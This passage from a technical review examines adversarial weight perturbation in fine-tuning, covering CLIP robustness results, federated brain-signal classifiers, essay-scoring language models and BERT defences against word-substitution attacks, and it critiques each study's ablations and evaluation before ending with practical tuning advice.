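| CLIP, not fine-tuned | 63.4 | 0.0 | 55.6 | 0.0 | 59.3 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9 | 0.0 | 56.0 | 0.0 | 57.2 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 52.5 | 24.4 | 37.2 | 17.3 | 38.8 | 20.8 |
| PMG-AFT | 58.2 | 26.8 | 41.6 | 18.9 | 45.2 | 22.0 |
| GRACE | 74.2 | 25.4 | 54.4 | 20.6 | 59.6 | 21.1 |

GRACE's strength is its clean accuracy, which is 16 points higher than PMG-AFT's on ImageNet at similar robustness. The paper also reports that GRACE has the best average adversarial accuracy, 22.4% against 19.6% for PMG-AFT. However, a quarter of that average comes from unattacked, naturally difficult photographs, which is why undefended CLIP averages 8.8%. Over the three columns for attacked images, PMG-AFT averages 22.6% and GRACE 22.4%. On a version of CLIP that divides images into smaller patches, GRACE leads by 33.3% to 32.0%.

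Some of the clean accuracy probably comes from training fewer parameters. TeCoA with LoRA reached 60.0% on clean ImageNet images, up from 52.5%. PMG-AFT reached 70.0% when it trained only added prompt vectors. Both scored within 0.3 points of GRACE on the paper's adversarial average.

The ablation does not isolate the effect of weight perturbation. LoRA fine-tuning on clean images scores 8.2% on the adversarial average, and adding the perturbation loss raises this to 17.2%. But that loss also adds attacked images to the training, and the table has no results for attacked images without weight perturbation, or for ordinary AWP. The evidence for the curvature-based ranks is stronger, since adding them raised the average from 17.2% to 22.2% and clean accuracy from 71.0% to 72.5%.

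All the accuracies under attack come from just one of AutoAttack's four attacks, a version of PGD that maximises cross-entropy. A network that nearly matches ordinary fine-tuning on clean images and PMG-AFT under attack would be remarkable, so the result needs testing with the full AutoAttack, including the attack that uses no gradients.

### Weight perturbation on each client

Federated learning trains one network on data that stay with their owners. In each round, a server sends the current weights to some of the clients, each client trains briefly on its own data, and the server averages the results. *SAFE* (Jia, Chen and Wu, 2026) applies this to brain-computer interfaces that classify electrical signals recorded from the scalp. The network starts from random weights, so this is not fine-tuning in the usual sense, but after the first round each client starts from weights trained partly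 on other people's data and trains for only two epochs per round.

Each client alters its signals with a single gradient step of 0.03 times the signal's standard deviation, then takes one AWP step with γ = 0.01, without a warm-up. Each client also keeps its own batch-normalisation layers, which use the current batch's mean and variance even at test time. No client ever holds the test subject's data.

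The ablation runs every combination of the three components, so it isolates the weight step. The table shows how many points of accuracy AWP adds in each case. The movement task has six classes of imagined movement, and the stimulus task is to classify whether a stimulus was the target. White-box attacks, unlike black-box attacks, use the network's gradients.

| AWP added to | Movement, clean | Movement, white-box | Movement, black-box | Stimulus, clean | Stimulus, white-box | Stimulus, black-box |
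| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain federated training | +0.1 | +3.7 | +0.4 | +3.0 | +3.4 | +2.4 |
| Local normalisation | −0.4 | +2.7 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Altered signals | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 | +0.7 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Both | +1.2 | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.3 | +0.8 |

AWP improved all six results when the other two components were present. Without local normalisation, it did not improve accuracy on altered signals in the movement task, but that network had barely learned the task. Its accuracy on clean signals was 26%, compared with 17% for guessing. Jia and colleagues write that AWP alone significantly lowers clean accuracy, but in their results clean accuracy did not fall on one task and rose by three points on the other. The ablation results are averages over five repeats with no measure of spread, so the one-point gains are uncertain.

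### Language models trained on unaltered text

In language-model fine-tuning, AWP is often used without any attack on the inputs. It then works like SAM with a perturbation limit relative to the size of the weights, and serves as a regulariser to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Essay Scoring with Adversarial Weights Perturbation and Metric-specific AttentionPooling*, fine-tuned the language model DeBERTa to grade essays by school pupils learning English. Each essay has six scores between 1 and 5, for qualities such as grammar and vocabulary. They started AWP at epoch 2. They presented tuning its step size and magnitude as the study's main aim, but reported no results for different values of either.

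They measured the typical prediction error (the root mean squared error, averaged over the six scores) in five-fold cross-validation. It was 0.4477 without AWP and 0.4457 with it. The improvement is under half a percent of the error, about the same as from changing how the model pools its features. They don't report the spread between runs. Nobody altered the essays to mislead the model, so even a large improvement would not be evidence of robustness to attack.

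In *Automated Essay Scoring in Argumentative Writing*, Hicke, Tian and colleagues (2023) used a different rule for when to start AWP with the same family of models. They perturbed the weights whenever the training loss was below a set threshold. The delay therefore depends on how quickly the model learns, and the perturbation stops if the loss rises back above the threshold. They did not compare runs with and without AWP, so the rule remains untested.

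### Isolating the weight step in text

Text consists of discrete words, so adversarial training usually perturbs the embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model. *Weight Perturbation as Defense against Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) adds AWP to two such methods while fine-tuning the language model BERT. One perturbs the embeddings with PGD. The other, FreeLB, also averages the training gradients over the attack steps, and its baseline is an enhanced version called FreeLB++.

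They tested with three attacks that replace words or characters, each with and without extra limits on the changes. The table shows the effect of adding AWP, in points. The results under attack summarise all six tests.

| Data | Embedding attack | Clean | Attacked, average | Attacked, range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | PGD | +0.4 | −0.2 | −1.7 to +1.3 |
| SST-2 | FreeLB | 0.0 | +2.0 | +1.4 to +2.8 |
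| AG News (news topics) | PGD | −0.2 | −1.5 | −2.8 to +0.6 |
| AG News | FreeLB | −0.9 | +2.2 | −1.0 to +4.0 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | PGD | +0.5 | +5.4 | +1.4 to +8.9 |
| IMDB | FreeLB | −0.1 | +1.7 | 0.0 to +3.1 |

Only the gain on IMDB with PGD is large. Each attack ran on 1,000 texts, so an accuracy near 30% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and most of the other differences could be noise.

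The perturbation may have been too small. Its relative size was 0.00001 per step and at most 0.0001 over ten steps, which is a hundredth of the usual γ for images. At a common BERT learning rate of 0.00002, the Adam optimiser can move a weight of typical size (about 0.04) by up to 0.05% in one update, so the whole weight perturbation, at 0.01%, could be smaller than a single training step. The method also needed more compute because it takes a weight step after every embedding step, which roughly doubles the number of forward and backward passes.

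Xu and colleagues got much larger gains from their own variant, which beat FreeLB with AWP by an average of 7.8 points on SST-2 and 9.5 on IMDB, but did not beat it on AG News. It also subtracts a running sum of past weight perturbations from the weights. Those perturbations point in directions that increase the loss, so subtracting them acts as an extra descent step with momentum, and faster optimisation could explain part of the gain.

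Their training curves on SST-2 give some evidence that AWP reduces robust overfitting, its original purpose. Over 40 epochs, which is longer than most people fine-tune BERT, accuracy under attack fell late in training with FreeLB++ but was still improving after epoch 35 with AWP.

### Settings that differ from training from scratch

| Setting | From scratch | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perturbation size γ | 0.005 to 0.01 | Include smaller values, such as 0.001 |
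| Start of AWP | First batch | First batch, or after about an epoch if the output layer is new |
| Input budget | Full from the start | Gradual rise if the pre-trained network is not robust |
| Layers perturbed | All filters and weight matrices | Only those being trained |
| Held-out tests | Clean and attacked images | The same, plus shifted data and tasks the model could already do |

With LoRA, the norm used to set the perturbation limit must be chosen carefully. The matrix B normally starts at zero, so a limit relative to the norms of A and B allows no effective perturbation at first and loosens as the correction BA grows, which acts as an automatic warm-up. A limit relative to the norm of the full matrix W₀ + BA provides no such warm-up and can allow a perturbation larger than the correction learned so far.

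Numerical precision also matters more, because fine-tuning programs often compute in 16-bit arithmetic. Even in the more precise of the two common formats, neighbouring numbers differ by 0.05% to 0.1%. Rounding would mostly remove a perturbation of 0.01%, even if the program keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights. A quick check is to compare the loss on one batch before and after adding v. If the loss does not rise, the perturbation is not affecting the computation.
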